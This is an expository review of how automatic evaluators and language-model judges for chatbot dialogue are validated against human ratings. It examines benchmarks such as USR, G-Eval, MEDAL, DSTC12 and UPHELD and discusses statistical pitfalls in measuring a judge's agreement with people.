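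The chatbot soon stopped holding a conversation. Depending on the evaluator, it gave the same reply to everything, repeated parts of the context, or put words from the context into a fixed template. The table compares some of the chatbot's scores on PersonaChat with those for human responses. "Retrieval" and "wording" are rebuilt versions of two parts of USR, and ATT is an evaluator trained to distinguish human responses from generated ones.

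| Evaluator | Human responses | Fixed reply | Copy of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| USR, wording | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| USR, combined | 7.51 | Not found | 8.93 |
| ATT | 0.002 | 0.81 | 0.0001 |

The speaker in the fixed reply for the wording score is a stay-at-home mom who hasn't decided what to do in life. The reply makes sense as English, but not as an answer to a musician saying hello. The reply that ATT scored highest was a string of exclamation marks, numbers and swear words.

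These evaluators had passed the ordinary test. In the same study, the combined USR score had Spearman correlations of 0.56 to 0.59 with crowd ratings on three corpora, among the best results of any evaluator. It could still rate a copied context above a human response because the rated chatbots were unlikely to copy the context. The problem becomes serious when developers use an evaluator's scores to choose or train a chatbot, because this rewards such faults.

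Smaller changes can also distort an evaluator's scores. Deriu and colleagues cite a 2019 study of ADEM, an early evaluator trained on human ratings, in which removing the punctuation from a response raised its score in 64% of cases. Mehri and colleagues say that an evaluator should give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase.

Researchers can check for these weaknesses without collecting new ratings. They can run the evaluator on replies that copy the context, one fixed reply used for every context, and good responses with words removed, then compare the scores with those of ordinary human responses. If the damaged or irrelevant responses score as high as the human ones, a good correlation on the benchmark isn't enough reason to use the evaluator.

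## Testing language models as judges

An LLM judge scores dialogue by following instructions much like a human rater's, and it doesn't need training on dialogue ratings. Researchers often use the Topical-Chat half of the USR data to check whether the judge's scores match human ratings.

### How G-Eval produces a score

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that later studies still use or compare with their own. For engagingness, the prompt contains the conversation, the response and the interesting fact it was supposed to use. The scoring rule, from 1 for a dull response to 3 for an interesting fact, copies the USR rule for Interesting almost word for word, so the model judges the same quality as the human raters did, under a different name. The prompt also lists steps written by a language model and ends with a blank for the score.

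A judge that can only answer 1, 2 or 3 gives many responses the same score, and models tend to overuse one number. G-Eval therefore weights each possible score by the probability that the model would give it:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3

GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers asked it for a score 20 times and counted how often it gave each one. If one response gets two 1s, eleven 2s and seven 3s, its score is 0.10 × 1 + 0.55 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 = 2.25. Another response with one 1, sixteen 2s and three 3s scores 2.10. The most common answer is 2 in both cases, but the averages put the first response ahead. With only 20 answers, each average has a standard error of 0.10 to 0.14, so another 20 answers for each response could easily reverse the order.

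The researchers used news summaries, not dialogue, to measure how much these refinements help. Averaging raised GPT-4's mean Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.50 to 0.51, and GPT-3.5's from 0.35 to 0.40. Asking GPT-4 for a score from 1 to 5, without detailed criteria or steps, still gave a correlation of 0.48.

### G-Eval's results on Topical-Chat

The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings. They are now mainly of historical interest, because both GPT models are several generations old.

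| Quality | USR | UniEval | G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | G-Eval with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.325 | 0.455 | 0.539 | 0.565 |
| Coherence | 0.377 | 0.602 | 0.544 | 0.605 |
| Engagingness | 0.465 | 0.573 | 0.691 | 0.631 |
| Groundedness | 0.447 | 0.577 | 0.567 | 0.551 |

The UniEval column depends on which correlations the original table gives for UniEval. The table's headings list Pearson and Spearman correlations, but its caption lists Spearman and Kendall, another rank correlation that usually gives lower values. The headings fit most rows, but UniEval's row seems to follow the caption. Its second figure for engagingness is 0.430, although Zhong and colleagues had reported a Spearman correlation of 0.61. For every quality, the second figure is also about three quarters of the first, a typical ratio of Kendall to Spearman. The table here therefore uses UniEval's first figures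 as Spearman correlations. On this reading, GPT-4's average lead over UniEval, a much smaller model, is 0.04 instead of 0.17, and UniEval is ahead on groundedness.

G-Eval's lead over USR is larger, but the figures don't show how much of it comes from the judge. USR's figures match those Mehri and Eskenazi published in 2020, which leave out the original human messages. Liu, Iter and colleagues say only that they calculated correlations "for each turn", following Zhong and colleagues. They don't say whether they included the human messages, or whether they pooled all the responses or calculated a correlation for each context and averaged the results. Including the human messages would probably help G-Eval, since raters found them much more interesting than the chatbot's responses.

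GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4, which the researchers took as a sign that the benchmark is relatively easy for G-Eval. But both were well below the estimated ceiling of about 0.9 for Interesting. GPT-4 may also have been at a disadvantage because its scores came from 20 samples, while GPT-3.5's came from the actual probabilities.

The same paper warns that judges may favour text written by language models. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's news summaries higher average scores than human-written ones, even when people preferred the human-written summary. The USR data can't reveal this bias because none of the responses come from a large language model.

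### 30 models and deliberately damaged responses

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* compares 30 models from 2023 on 12 datasets, six of single responses and six of whole conversations. ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 gave scores from 1 to 5. The 28 open models were given yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response was relevant, and the score was the probability they assigned to "yes".

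Many of the scores this study treated as human came from GPT-4. Five of the six conversation datasets had no human ratings of the qualities being judged, so the researchers used GPT-4 to supply them and to fill gaps in the other datasets. This seems to have inflated the judges' results. For Tulu, one of the best open models, the correlation for specificity was 0.43 with the gaps filled and 0.19 on human ratings alone. Part of that difference may come from the datasets, because only one had human ratings for specificity.

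The next table uses human ratings only and includes GPT-4, which the researchers tested separately. The figures are average Pearson correlations for single responses.

| Quality | Datasets with human ratings | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Understandability | 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Interestingness | 3 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
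| Specificity | 1 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Overall | 6 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

For whole conversations, only FED had human ratings. GPT-4's correlation there was 0.69 for engagingness and 0.76 for coherence.

The researchers also damaged good responses and conversations in specific ways and checked whether seven of the models, not including GPT-4, lowered their scores by more than a set amount. The table shows how often they did.

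| Damage | PaLM 2 | ChatGPT | Best of five open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random response | 62% | 39% | 43% |
| Contradiction | 53% | 10% | 54% |
| Dull response | 43% | 11% | 26% |
| Repetition within a response | 13% | 14% | 7% |
| Shuffled conversation | 44% | 54% | 16% |
| Self-contradiction in a conversation | 37% | 8% | 65% |
| Duplicated messages in a conversation | 23% | 10% | 67% |

On average, ChatGPT's ratings correlated slightly better with human ratings than PaLM 2's did, but ChatGPT missed nine in ten contradictions. A researcher who chose a judge of persona consistency by its overall correlation could have picked one that usually misses contradictions, such as a dog owner denying having pets.

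In some of the misses, the score fell, but by too little to count. This probably explains why Baize, another open model, detected only 4% of the random responses even though its scores had a correlation of 0.45 with people's relevance ratings. The small size of the drops doesn't matter for a correlation, but it does matter to anyone who wants to reject responses below a fixed score.

### Measuring a judge's reliability

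Choi and colleagues used item response theory to examine seven judges from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 models. The method comes from exam design, where it estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. Choi and colleagues treated each chatbot response as a student and each version of the judge's prompt as a question. They used the original prompt, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

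Their graded response model assumes that each response has a hidden quality, θ. A prompt gives the judge a slightly noisy impression of that quality, and the score depends on which cut points the impression passes. The probability of a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

where βₖ is the cut point for score k, and α measures how sharply the prompt separates good responses from bad ones. Suppose α is 2, the cut point for a 2 is −0.5, and the cut point for a 3 is 1. A response with a quality of 0.5 has an 88% chance of at least a 2 and a 27% chance of a 3. Its chances of getting exactly 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 12%, 61% and 27%.

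Fitting the model to a judge's scores gives an estimate of each response's quality, with an uncertainty. If V is the variance of the estimates and U is their average squared uncertainty, then

reliability = V / (V + U)

With a V of 0.8 and a U of 0.2, reliability is 0.8. Choi and colleagues regard anything above 0.7 as acceptable. This calculation doesn't use human ratings, so the table also shows the Pearson correlations between the judges' scores and human ratings on Topical-Chat. Each range covers all seven judges.

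| Quality | Scale | Reliability | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 0–1 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.25–0.38 |
| Naturalness | 1–3 | 0.57–0.87 | 0.26–0.49 |
| Coherence | 1–3 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.21–0.30 |
| Engagingness | 1–3 | 0.70–0.87 | 0.31–0.48 |
| Groundedness | 0–1 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.40–0.54 |

Reliability is a poor guide to agreement with people. All seven judges were reliable on coherence, where they agreed with people least.

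The low reliability for understandability doesn't mean that the judges were erratic. They answered the four versions of the prompt very consistently, scoring at least 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of internal consistency. The likelier cause is the yes-or-no scale. If quality follows a bell curve, as the model assumes, and a judge makes no errors at all, the share of the variation in quality that its answers capture is

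φ(c)² / (p(1 − p))

where p is the share of responses that get a "yes" and φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the cut point. This is 0.64 when half the responses get a "yes", but only 0.34 when 90% do. A flawless judge that found 90% of responses understandable would therefore look as unreliable as the worst judge in the table.

When Choi and colleagues switched from a three-point scale to a five-point one, reliability for engagingness rose to between 0.91 and 0.94. Most of this gain would be expected from the scale alone, because even with ideally placed cut points, three scores can capture only about 81% of the variation in quality, while five can capture 92%. The gain doesn't show that the extra distinctions match the ones people make. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further improvement.

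As printed, the prompt sets a scale of 1 to 5 for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, but its answer format gives a range of 1 to 3. It also has no place for the fact, although the judge must score whether the response uses "that fact". The judges' groundedness scores still correlated most strongly with people's, perhaps because any trivia in a response usually came from the fact.

These problems may help explain why the judges did worse than G-Eval with the older GPT-4, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 for coherence. Choi and colleagues also asked for all five scores at once and used a single answer rather than an average. With so many differences, the results can't show whether newer models are better or worse judges.

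More detailed instructions generally made the scores less sensitive to small changes in wording but barely changed reliability. Detailed instructions can also lead a model to rate something different from what the human raters rated. Under the detailed definition of groundedness, unsupported claims lower the score, while the USR raters judged only whether a response used the fact.

Judges can also use a scale differently from people. Llama 4 Scout's engagingness scores had a correlation of 0.34 with people's but a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.11, because they rose and fell somewhat with people's scores but were too high or too low overall. Choi and colleagues suggest that rescaling a judge's scores may fix part of this mismatch.

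### Judges that contradict themselves

A judge that compares responses can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking fits all three preferences. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with eight small open models from 2023 and 2024. For each Topical-Chat context, the models compared every pair of the six responses in both orders.

For engagingness, the average rate of such cycles was 0.44 per group of three responses, compared with 0.25 if coin flips decided each preference. Some of this inconsistency must come from judges changing their preference when the responses swap places. Six responses form 20 groups of three, and if the order of the responses didn't affect a judge's preference, at most eight of these groups could be cyclic, a rate of 0.40.

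To reduce this order effect, Qian and colleagues averaged the two orders. If a judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when it comes second, A's combined probability is 60%. They then combined the eight judges into a jury, giving each judge k a value σₖ for how noisy it is. The probability that judge k prefers response i to response j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ) / σₖ))

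where sᵢ and sⱼ are the qualities of the responses. For a quality difference of 1, a judge with a σ of 1 prefers the better response with a probability of 73%, and one with a σ of 4 with a probability of 56%. The program estimates the qualities and the σ values together from the comparisons, without human ratings, and noisy judges get less influence.

The table shows Spearman correlations with human judgments. Qian and colleagues calculated these within each set of six responses and then averaged them, so they aren't directly comparable with correlations calculated across all responses. "Winners only" means the method ignores how confident a judge was.

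| Judge | Engagingness | Average of four qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Jury, simple average | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Jury, weighted by noise | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Jury, weighted by noise, winners only | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B alone, winners only | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B alone, winners only | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Weighting the judges worked better than simple averaging, but on Topical-Chat the gain was statistically significant only for naturalness. The best single judge, Gemma, still beat the whole jury. Identifying the best judge required human ratings, so a jury makes most sense when there are no ratings to choose a judge with.

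Consistent judges can still be inaccurate. Qian and colleagues point out that if most of the judges consistently prefer longer responses, the jury will too. The method also needs the models' internal probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

### Asking yes-or-no questions

Another approach replaces a broad score with several narrow questions. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested such a checklist with 12 judges. They attribute much of the disagreement between judges to rating subjective criteria on scales, and report that their checklist scores correlate strongly with human scores.

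*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) presents BinEval, a method in which a language model writes yes-or-no questions from a description of the task. A judge answers each question separately, and BinEval combines the answers into a score. For the USR Interesting scale, the questions might include "Does the response present a specific fact?" and "Does it offer an opinion?" Cho, Chawla and colleagues report that BinEval matches or beats G-Eval and UniEval on Topical-Chat and two sets of summaries.

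Ten yes-or-no questions can produce eleven different totals, so the low reliability of a single yes-or-no score isn't an argument against this method. The answers also show why a response lost points, much as ABC-Eval's behaviour labels do. But the questions have to cover the qualities the raters were told to value.

### Whether judges have already seen the ratings

The USR ratings have been public since 2020, so any of these language models may have been trained on them. This problem, known as contamination, could make a judge look better than it would on new responses. A model could have memorised the scores. The Topical-Chat conversations are public too, so it could also recognise the original human messages and rate them highly for that reason.

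The results make large-scale memorisation of the scores unlikely. A judge that remembered the average ratings and used them would have a correlation close to 1, but the seven judges in the study by Choi and colleagues reached 0.54 at most. This evidence is indirect and doesn't rule out a smaller advantage from memorisation. It also doesn't cover late-2026 models, since every judge whose generation is given here dates from 2025 or earlier.

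A more direct test would be to show a model part of the published ratings file and ask it for the rest. If it reproduced the scores, it must have seen them. Failing to do so would prove less, because a model can be influenced by text it can't reproduce. Researchers could also collect new responses to new conversations, have people rate them under the USR instructions, and compare the judge's correlations with the old and new ratings. The new responses would need to be similar in quality to the old ones, because otherwise a lower correlation might only mean that they were harder to tell apart.

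Qian and colleagues also used NovelEval, a set of 21 questions published after GPT-4's release. That timing protected the set from contamination when GPT-4 was the judge, but several of the judges they used came out in 2024, after the set was public, and may have seen the questions in training.

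## Replacing responses from outdated chatbots

The responses in the USR, GRADE and FED data also come from chatbots far weaker than the ones people now use, a problem that new responses would fix. In July 2024, Mendonça and colleagues argued that this makes such benchmarks poor tests of LLM judges. Many of the old responses are so bad that almost any judge can spot them. The questions also suit old chatbots, because they cover fluency and relevance, which newer chatbots nearly always achieve. A fluent response that contradicts an earlier message can still get a high human score if the guidelines direct raters' attention elsewhere.

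One of their examples uses a context from FED in which someone says they are chatting with clients online and the other person asks what service they provide. Mitsuku replied, "Is there only one?", which GPT-4 rated 2 out of 5 for relevance. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, which are also old now, replied to the same context, and GPT-4 gave both replies a 5 for fluency and a 5 for relevance, so these scores don't distinguish between the two newer replies.

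### A test on 100 newer dialogues

Mendonça and colleagues then tested judges on 100 dialogues from SODA, a collection of conversations in which GPT-3.5 wrote both sides. Three members of their research group, two of whom co-wrote the paper, marked whether each dialogue was fluent, coherent and in line with common sense, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5.

They found no fluency faults but 12 incoherent dialogues. In one, a speaker who plans to return to their home country says "it's not like we're moving to different countries", then invites their partner to visit them there. The raters gave this dialogue an overall score of 2, and GPT-4 gave it a 5.

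The table shows how GPT-4's scores correlated with the human scores under three prompts. LLM-Eval is a method for getting every score with a single prompt.

| GPT-4's prompt | Coherence | Common sense | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| LLM-Eval | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| The raters' own guidelines | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Given the raters' guidelines, GPT-4 labeled six of the 100 dialogues incoherent, and only two of those were among the 12 that people had labeled incoherent. For yes-or-no labels, the correlation between GPT-4 and people depends on four counts: 2 dialogues labeled incoherent by both, 4 by GPT-4 only, 10 by people only, and 84 by neither.

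r = (2 × 84 − 4 × 10) / √(6 × 94 × 12 × 88) = 0.17

GPT-3.5 correctly marked one dialogue as incoherent and marked no others, which gives it a correlation of 0.27 by the same formula. This is higher than GPT-4's correlation, even though GPT-4 found two incoherent dialogues, because GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms. For faults this rare, the number a judge catches is more informative than a correlation.

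The overall correlation of 0.38 is well below the 0.71 that LLM-Eval had reached on whole FED conversations, partly because most SODA dialogues were good, so their scores varied less. Disagreement among the raters also limited the highest achievable correlation to about 0.77. With 100 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval around 0.38 runs from about 0.20 to 0.54.

### What the old sets can still test

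The old ratings still separate weak evaluators from stronger ones. *SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) tested several evaluators on single responses from FED and found Spearman correlations with human ratings of overall quality of 0.32 for UniEval, 0.50 for Llama 3 8B and 0.59 for GPT-4 Turbo. On the Topical-Chat responses from the DSTC10 competition, the correlations were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.41, respectively.

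An old set therefore works as a minimum requirement for evaluators. An evaluator that can't recognise an irrelevant reply from Mitsuku is unlikely to notice a subtle contradiction, but passing this easier test doesn't show that it can. Some of the old criteria, such as whether a response is interesting or uses the speaker's persona, matter just as much for new chatbots, although the old responses may no longer be a good way to test evaluators on them.

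### The first ratings of ChatGPT

Of the common benchmarks Mendonça and colleagues surveyed, only the test data from the 2023 competition, DSTC11, included responses from ChatGPT. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* describes 59 English conversations with ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and BlenderBot 3. Crowd workers rated about 1,700 responses and then the whole conversations. The organizers report that agreement among the workers was close to random until they used only workers they already knew to be reliable.

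The "content richness" question is outdated because it gives higher scores to long sentences that mention many things and use emotional words, which would favour a chatbot that writes too much.

The best team's correlation for whole conversations averaged 0.69 across English, Chinese and Spanish, weighted equally, but the Spanish part has only three conversations. Without Spanish, the team's average falls to 0.62 and the organizers' baseline falls from 0.50 to 0.35.

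### Soda-Eval: GPT-4's ratings, checked by people

Soda-Eval is much larger, with 122,648 responses from 10,000 SODA dialogues. GPT-4 listed any faults in each response and then scored it from 1 to 5. This cost about one cent per response, compared with an estimated 30 cents for a human rater. GPT-4 found no faults in 75% of the responses and gave 81% the top score. The most common faults were incoherence (7%) and a lack of engagement (6.5%), which mostly meant unhelpful or vague replies such as "ok".

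Three raters each judged whether GPT-4 had correctly identified the faults in 200 responses, only a small part of the total, and on average they agreed with it 86% of the time. Their agreement with each other was modest, with a kappa of 0.36. The sample appears to include responses in which GPT-4 found no faults, so the share of reported faults that were correct could be lower than 86%.

In a second check, five raters scored 100 responses from 1 to 5. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the raters' average, compared with 0.75 for each rater's own scores. This comparison favors the human raters, because the average includes their own scores. A typical rater's correlation with the average of the other four would be only about 0.58.

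Raters then saw GPT-4's list of faults, but not its score, and could revise their own scores. Their correlation with the average rose to 0.86 and GPT-4's to 0.82. They changed scores only where GPT-4 had listed a fault, and mostly lowered them. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that such lists could help crowd workers miss fewer faults. The lists could also just pull raters towards GPT-4's opinion. Adding some invented faults would show how easily raters defer to GPT-4.

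Soda-Eval has human scores for only 100 responses, so it mainly measures how well an evaluator agrees with GPT-4. Training on GPT-4's assessments raised the Spearman correlation of Phi-3-mini, a small open model, from 0.30 to 0.59 on Soda-Eval. On the human-rated Topical-Chat responses from DSTC10, the same training raised it only from 0.33 to 0.36. Much of the gain on Soda-Eval therefore seems to come from imitating GPT-4 on that benchmark's kind of dialogue.

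### DSTC12: students rate their own conversations

For the next competition, in 2025, users provided the ratings. According to *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, undergraduates chatted with a chatbot for about 15 turns on an assigned topic, such as finding an apartment or something that was bothering them, and then filled in a survey about ten qualities. The test set has 120 conversations with six chatbots from late 2024: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama 3, a Cohere model and Mistral Nemo.

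Two teams entered evaluators, and neither beat the organizers' baseline, a prompted Llama 3 8B with an average correlation of 0.168. Because the rules limited entrants to small open models, this is no guide to the best judges available. But even 0.168 is too generous. The organizers averaged the sizes of the ten correlations and ignored their signs, so an evaluator earned credit for ranking conversations the wrong way round. Eight of the 30 published correlations appear to be negative. Restoring the signs changes the averages and swaps the two teams:

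| Evaluator | Official average | Average with signs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| Team 1 | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| Team 2 | 0.136 | 0.090 |

Under the official method, an evaluator that scored 120 conversations at random would average about 0.07 instead of 0.

The organizers ignored the signs of the correlations because some teams might have reversed a scale by mistake. That doesn't fit the results for all three evaluators, which had negative correlations for skill but positive ones for talent and capability. Students answered almost identical questions about these three qualities. Chance is a more likely explanation for most of the small values. With 120 conversations, a correlation needs to be about 0.18 to be statistically significant. Only ten of the 30 are that large, although the organizers describe most of the 30 as significant.

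Students and the baseline judge also worked from different definitions:

| Quality | What students answered | What the judge assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | "Do you think your conversational partner had genuine empathy?" | Whether the chatbot showed understanding and compassion |
| Proactivity | Whether responses moved the conversation along different topics | Whether the chatbot anticipated the user's needs |
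| Curiosity | "How much did the chatbot try to get to know you?" | Whether it explored the topic further or encouraged deeper discussion |

A student who thinks software can't have genuine empathy could give a warm and attentive reply the lowest score, while a judge following its instructions would give the reply a high one. This mismatch may partly explain the baseline's correlation of 0.06 for empathy.

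All three evaluators also made the same mistake with Mistral, a chatbot they rated relatively highly but students ranked much lower. The organizers think this probably explains why correlations were lower on the test set than during development, but they don't know why the evaluators made the mistake. Averaging the three evaluators' scores wouldn't have corrected it.

Each conversation was scored only by the one person who had it, so there is no way to calculate how far agreement between raters limits an evaluator. The organizers also list only six participants for the test set, so one student's habits could affect many of the scores.

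### MEDAL: 100 dialogues in each of six languages

In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2025) used language models to produce the conversations and people to rate them. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 simulated users, each with a scene, a persona and a mood, in conversations with eight open chatbots of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote directly in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese or Spanish, which avoids the English influence found in translated dialogues. GPT-4.1 then checked nearly 36,000 conversations for eight kinds of fault based on ABC-Eval's labels, and the researchers used the results to select 100 conversations per language.

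Chatbots are still not fluent in every language. Some German responses from the Qwen 2.5 models contained Chinese or English words. The researchers excluded these conversations from the final set because a simple rule can detect the mixed languages.

Two people rated each selected conversation, except in German and Spanish, which had one rater each. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the overall score and four of the faults.

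| Language | Overall | Lacks empathy | Incoherent | Repetitive | Not factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Chinese | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| French | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.84 |

Raters agreed most about factual errors, which they could look up. In interviews afterwards, several attributed the remaining disagreements to personal opinion.

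Mendonça and colleagues tested six judges on the set. GPT-4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the overall scores, 0.466, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 0.447. OpenAI's o3 had the highest Pearson correlation, 0.453, compared with 0.447 for GPT-4.1. If alpha approximates the correlation between two raters, the highest correlation a judge could reach is about 0.64 in Chinese and 0.80 in English, so disagreement between people partly explains why the judges' correlations are below 1.

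The judges did worse at naming specific faults. The researchers measured this with F1, which combines the share of a judge's reports that were right with the share of real faults it found. No judge reached 0.4 for missing empathy, and results for common sense and relevance were similar. In one English example, a user is disheartened by the decline of organized religion and asks for data on global trends. The chatbot asks whether she has seen any numbers herself. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the conversation a 5, while people gave it 3.5 because the chatbot hadn't answered the question.

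The same judges scored above 0.8 at recognising conversations without a given fault, but that score is very easy to reach. If 10 of 100 conversations lack empathy, a judge that never reports a problem gets an F1 of 0.95 for recognising the other 90 and 0 for recognising those 10.

### When the judge also picks the test

GPT-4.1 both chose the conversations for MEDAL and ranked among the best judges. A hypothetical example shows how choosing the conversations can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge reports a fault in 500 of 10,000 conversations, 60% of those reports are right, and 3% of the other 9,500 conversations have a fault it missed. The judge then finds 300 faults and misses 285, so it catches 51% of them.

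If a benchmark is built from 200 conversations the judge reported and 200 it didn't, people will find about 120 faults in the first group and 6 in the second. On this set, the judge appears to catch 120 of 126 faults, or 95%.

MEDAL's selection was more complicated, but it also favors the model used to make it, GPT-4.1. Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge that faults GPT-4.1 could detect are overrepresented. Balancing the set by GPT-4.1's overall scores also spreads those scores out, which tends to raise its correlation more than the other judges'. GPT-4.1 may still be the best of the six, but its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is only 0.02 and o3 slightly beats it on the other measure, so a set selected by a different model could easily produce a different order. The finding that judges often miss a lack of empathy is safer, because the selection should have made that fault easier to detect, at least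 for GPT-4.1.

### UPHELD and other sets from 2026

For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to create both sides of 800 conversations, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. Their benchmark, UPHELD, includes newer chatbots than the other sets, among them GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. At each point in a conversation, a chatbot saw the messages so far and wrote the next one. Five people compared each response with the writer's and judged whether the two had the same content, whether they had the same style, and whether the chatbot's response was reasonable. People judged 30,715 responses in all.

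Only the last of these questions is about quality, and the chatbots scored almost the same on it. The other two measure similarity to a reference, which brings back the one-to-many problem. Under the instructions, a response that included everything in the writer's message and added further detail could score at most 3 out of 5 for content.

Subasic and colleagues argue that practical conversations leave less room for different answers. They had GPT-4o write two replies to each of 100 contexts and judge whether their content was similar. GPT-4o rated the two replies as similar for 93% of the UPHELD contexts and 74% of open-ended questions. But two replies from the same model are likely to resemble each other more than replies from two people.

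LLM judges did poorly on UPHELD, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.40 for content, while a simple measure of how close a response's meaning was to the writer's message reached 0.58. This is weak evidence about LLM judges in general, because Subasic and colleagues describe theirs as reference-free, and a judge that can't see the writer's message can't assess how closely a response matches it.

All five raters gave the same answer for about a quarter of the items. A yes-or-no judge matched the raters 93% of the time on those items, compared with 80% on items where only three or four raters agreed. Other researchers can make this comparison only if a benchmark publishes every rater's score.

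Newer judges' agreement with human ratings varies by dataset and by the quality being rated. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of 50 DailyDialog samples had correlations with human ratings of only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, but more than 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information. With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.34 is about 0.07 to 0.57. GPT-5.1 agreed with people much more closely on the role-play responses in *From Facts to Insights*.

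In the latest multilingual set, *PRIMEAPE* (2026), human raters compare two responses for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explain every choice in two or three sentences. They can answer "tie" or "I am not sure". None of the questions is about empathy or persona consistency.

### Choosing the responses, the faults and the raters

Fresh responses go out of date quickly. Soda-Eval dates from 2024 but uses responses from GPT-3.5, which was already old by then, and every chatbot in MEDAL is now several generations behind. A method that can generate a new set each year will last longer than any single set, if researchers keep some of the old items to compare results across years. Real users are better than simulated ones for exposing faults, because simulated users tend to be cooperative and rarely complain about bad answers. To test persona consistency, researchers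 would also have to assign the chatbot a persona, which Soda-Eval, DSTC12, MEDAL and UPHELD don't do. In MEDAL, only the simulated user has one.

How precisely a benchmark can measure an evaluator's ability to catch faulty responses depends more on the number of faulty responses than on the total. GPT-4 caught 2 of the 12 incoherent SODA dialogues (17%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 48%. If it caught the same share of 100 incoherent dialogues, the interval would be about 11% to 26%. If 12% of dialogues are incoherent, as in SODA, finding 100 would require rating more than 800.

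An LLM judge can reduce that work by picking out likely faults, as GPT-4.1 did for MEDAL. To avoid overstating the judge's success rate, researchers should also have people rate a random sample of the conversations it passed, and weight each group by its size in the full collection. In the invented example, each reported conversation in the benchmark represents 2.5 in the full collection, and each unreported one represents 47.5. With those weights, the judge's apparent success rate falls from 95% back to about 51%.

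Whether users or outsiders should rate a conversation depends on the question. Only users can report whether they felt understood, but they may not notice that message 20 contradicts message 3, which trained outsiders can go back and check. Researchers can ask both groups about the same conversations. Existing data may be enough for this, because the DSTC12 development set includes the 2023 student conversations that the DSTC11 organizers had used, with ratings from crowd workers. Comparing the students' scores with the crowd workers' would show how well outsiders can guess what users thought of ChatGPT. In either case, the model used as a judge needs to be asked the same question as the human raters, which in DSTC12 would have meant asking it about "genuine empathy" too.

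## Using ratings and evaluators to compare chatbots

Since a benchmark's ratings cover only old responses, researchers who want to compare two new chatbots need fresh ratings, an automatic evaluator, or both.

Mehri and Eskenazi recommend using the USR evaluator alongside human evaluation to choose between versions of a model and tune its settings. They advise against using it to claim that one method is better than another. They worry most about chatbots that closely resemble the models inside USR. For example, a chatbot that picks responses with a similar retrieval model would tend to pick the ones USR scores highly.

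### Correcting a judge with a sample of ratings

An evaluator's scores can support a claim about two chatbots if people check a random sample of them:

1. Choose contexts that resemble the conversations the chatbots will have in use.
2. Have each chatbot respond to every context.
3. Pick some contexts at random and have people rate the responses to them, without knowing which chatbot wrote which.
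4. Have an LLM judge score all the responses on the same question and scale.
5. For each chatbot, subtract the judge's average error on the rated responses from its average score on the others.

The last step comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. With n rated responses and N unrated ones, the estimate is

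corrected average = (1/N) Σ judge − (1/n) Σ (judge − human)

where the first sum covers the unrated responses and the second the rated ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes a proof that, for yes-or-no judgments, this estimate is unbiased for any number of rated responses. A small sample makes it noisier, but doesn't push it in either direction.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which people rate 100 responses from each chatbot:

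| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average score | 4.30 | 4.20 |
| Judge's average error (judge minus people) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Corrected average | 3.90 | 4.15 |

The judge put A ahead by 0.10, but after the correction B leads by 0.25.

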